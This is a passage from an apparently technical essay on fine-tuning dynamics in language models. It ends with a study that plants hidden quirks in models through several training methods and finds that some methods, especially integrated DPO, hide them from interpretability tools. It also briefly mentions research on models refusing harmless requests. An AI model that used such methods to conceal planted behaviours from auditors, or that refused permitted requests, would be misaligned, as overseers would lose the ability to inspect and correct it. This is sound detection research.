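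Here π lists the model's probabilities for the next token, η is the learning rate, and G is the error signal on the training example. K, the empirical NTK for the pair of prompts, turns that signal into changes in the logits on x′. A turns those into changes in log-probability, accounting for the fact that probabilities add up to 1. The formula holds for a single small step in either regime. In lazy fine-tuning, one could also predict the accumulated effect of many steps from the pretrained model alone.

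Ren and Sutherland use this framework to offer a hypothesis for why fine-tuning can strengthen certain hallucinations. If questions A and B are similar under the kernel, training on the answer to B also makes phrases and facts from that answer more likely in answers to A. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the equation to models that refuse harmless requests. It focuses on the first token of the reply because that token largely determines whether the model refuses.

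Ren and Sutherland's other main result is about direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. If DPO runs for too long on answers the model did not write itself, even the preferred answers can become less likely. They attribute this to a "squeezing effect".

Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 90%, the preferred answer 9% and the rejected answer 1%, and a step of size 1, taken directly on the logits, pushes down only the rejected answer. The rejected answer's logit falls by 0.99, while the other two rise in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.90 and 0.09. The new probabilities are about 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The preferred answer loses more than half of its probability because the most likely answer's logit rises much more. DPO also pushes the preferred answer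 up, so this effect appears only when that push is too weak to compensate.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) predicts that as the effect reaches more tokens, it will make the model's distribution more sharply peaked. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which extends the analysis to models that also process images, attributes the problem to rejected answers that already have very low probability under the model. It argues that limiting the gradients from these answers would solve the problem while keeping preference training.

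This kernel explanation of fine-tuning is useful even though it doesn't refer to circuits. It can identify which answers will change together, but explaining why the model treats two questions as similar still requires examining the features behind the kernel.

### Movement during longer post-training

Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how the last hidden layer changes over a model's whole training. They ran checkpoints on 15,000 passages of web text and calculated the effective rank of the activations,

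exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction. If 100 directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 100. If one direction has half of the variance and the other 99 divide the rest equally, it is about 20.

In pretraining, the effective rank first collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, then usually fell again. Post-training then raised or lowered it, depending on the method. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and DPO spread the activations over more directions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematical or coding problems, concentrated them in fewer. Li and colleagues link the expansion to better performance on data like the training examples and worse performance elsewhere. They link the contraction to higher rewards but less varied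 answers.

In the strict lazy limit the effective rank would not change, so these changes are evidence against treating all post-training as lazy. They are weaker evidence about whether training creates new features. Reinforcement learning could lower the effective rank just by amplifying a few directions that pretraining had already built. Conversely, the activations could all rotate without changing the rank. Separating these possibilities would require comparing individual directions before and after training, and comparing the model with its linear approximation.

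### What lazy fine-tuning would leave to find

Suppose that a fine-tuning run is lazy. To first order, its change to one weight matrix shifts that matrix's output on a new input x by

Δ(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ (hᵢ · h(x)) gᵢ,

where hᵢ and gᵢ are the pretrained activations and sensitivities on training example i, and cᵢ is the total correction the example called for. The formula has the same form as the one for hidden neurons in a lazy network with random weights, but learned activations have replaced raw inputs.

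A model might be fine-tuned to mention submarines whenever a conversation turns to war. Pretraining already gave it features for military topics, so its activations on a question about Napoleon resemble those on the training examples. Fine-tuning can then raise the score for "submarine" by moving the model in directions that already affected that score, without forming a new detector for wars or submarines.

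Whether this counts as a new circuit depends on the definition. A circuit is a set of connected features, and here fine-tuning has strengthened a connection between features that already existed. Laziness suggests that the connection will be hard to locate, because every matrix in every layer can contribute a little and removing any one contribution may have little effect. But the small contributions add up in the same direction, so the behaviour could be much easier to see by subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. Julian Minder and colleagues found that amplifying such differences was often enough to reveal what a narrowly fine-tuned model had learned. That fits the lazy account, though a new feature could also produce a visible difference.

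### Seven ways to train the same habit

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test. A *model organism* is a model that researchers deliberately train to have an unusual behaviour, to check whether interpretability tools find it. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 model organisms from OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which have about a billion parameters each. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

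They used seven training methods. Six added the quirk after normal training was complete, through DPO, imitation of example conversations, or training on synthetic documents that express the quirk indirectly. Each of these three was run both with the quirk data alone and with an equal amount of unrelated data added. The seventh method, *integrated DPO*, repeated OLMo's own DPO stage with less than 2.5% of the data altered to carry the quirk. Gemma received an added DPO stage of the same kind. They also trained 96 "students", each on the outputs of a "teacher" that had the quirk and was built from the other base model.

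A quirk that appears more often might be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training to make each version show it at a similar rate. In the integrated OLMo models, the quirk appeared in 31% of relevant answers for cakes, 12% for food and 81% for submarines. Nearly all the other directly trained versions were within six percentage points of their integrated counterparts. On unrelated prompts, the average rate was only 0.14%.

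One of their main tools was the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It described differences in activations on prompts unrelated to the quirk, and a second model tried to guess the quirk from those descriptions. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
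| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers given DPO after normal training | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

Results from other tools varied as much. The *logit lens* converts intermediate activations directly into scores for the next token. Applied to the difference in OLMo's final-layer activations, it gave submarine-related tokens a total probability of 0.69 in the model trained only on quirk conversations and 0.03 in the integrated model, although the integrated model mentioned submarines slightly more often. One layer earlier, the order was reversed, with 0.003 for the quirk-only model and 0.012 for the integrated model.

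Most rankings of the methods changed with the quirk, tool or base model, though integrated DPO was usually among the hardest to interpret. Adding unrelated data lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight OLMo comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, at least for the cake quirk, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain these differences.

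These results are relevant to laziness only by analogy, because Szablewski and colleagues did not measure how far the weights moved, whether the kernel changed or how well a linear approximation would have worked. A difference in readability is not evidence for either regime. Two lazy runs from the same pretrained weights share a kernel, but different training examples still produce different shifts. Those shifts could be equally effective on military questions and very different elsewhere.

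The lazy formula offers a possible reason why models trained with integrated DPO are harder to read. When every example carries the quirk, nothing in the data prevents the shift from affecting unrelated prompts, which are the ones the oracle is applied to. In integrated training, the other 97% or more of the data could limit this effect. If so, an equal amount of unrelated data should also have helped to hide the quirk, but it did so only sometimes. Szablewski and colleagues suggest instead that the unnatural style of the quirk data may leave a trace, which is absent in students trained on a teacher's ordinary-sounding answers.

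Training length also differed greatly. For the submarine quirk in OLMo, DPO after normal training took as few as 23 steps, while integrated DPO took about 3,000 at a quarter of the learning rate. The shorter run is more likely to have been lazy, but we can't tell from these settings whether either run was.

An additional test with SAEs looks more relevant, because the SAE came from the original Gemma model and could describe changes only in terms of old features. On unrelated prompts, only one of 12 fine-tuned models scored above the noise level. On military prompts that did not mention submarines, all five submarine models scored above it, because fine-tuning had increased the activity of features whose labels matched the quirk. We would expect this result if fine-tuning reweighted old features. But the SAE contains only old features, so it cannot show that no new ones formed, and the judge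 that scored the labels was not blind to the quirk.

Szablewski and colleagues have released the models, so a direct test is possible. For each model, someone could apply half of the weight change from fine-tuning and check whether the logits move half as far, then compare the effect of the full change with the linear formula's prediction. This would show whether the models that are hardest to interpret are also the furthest from lazy training.
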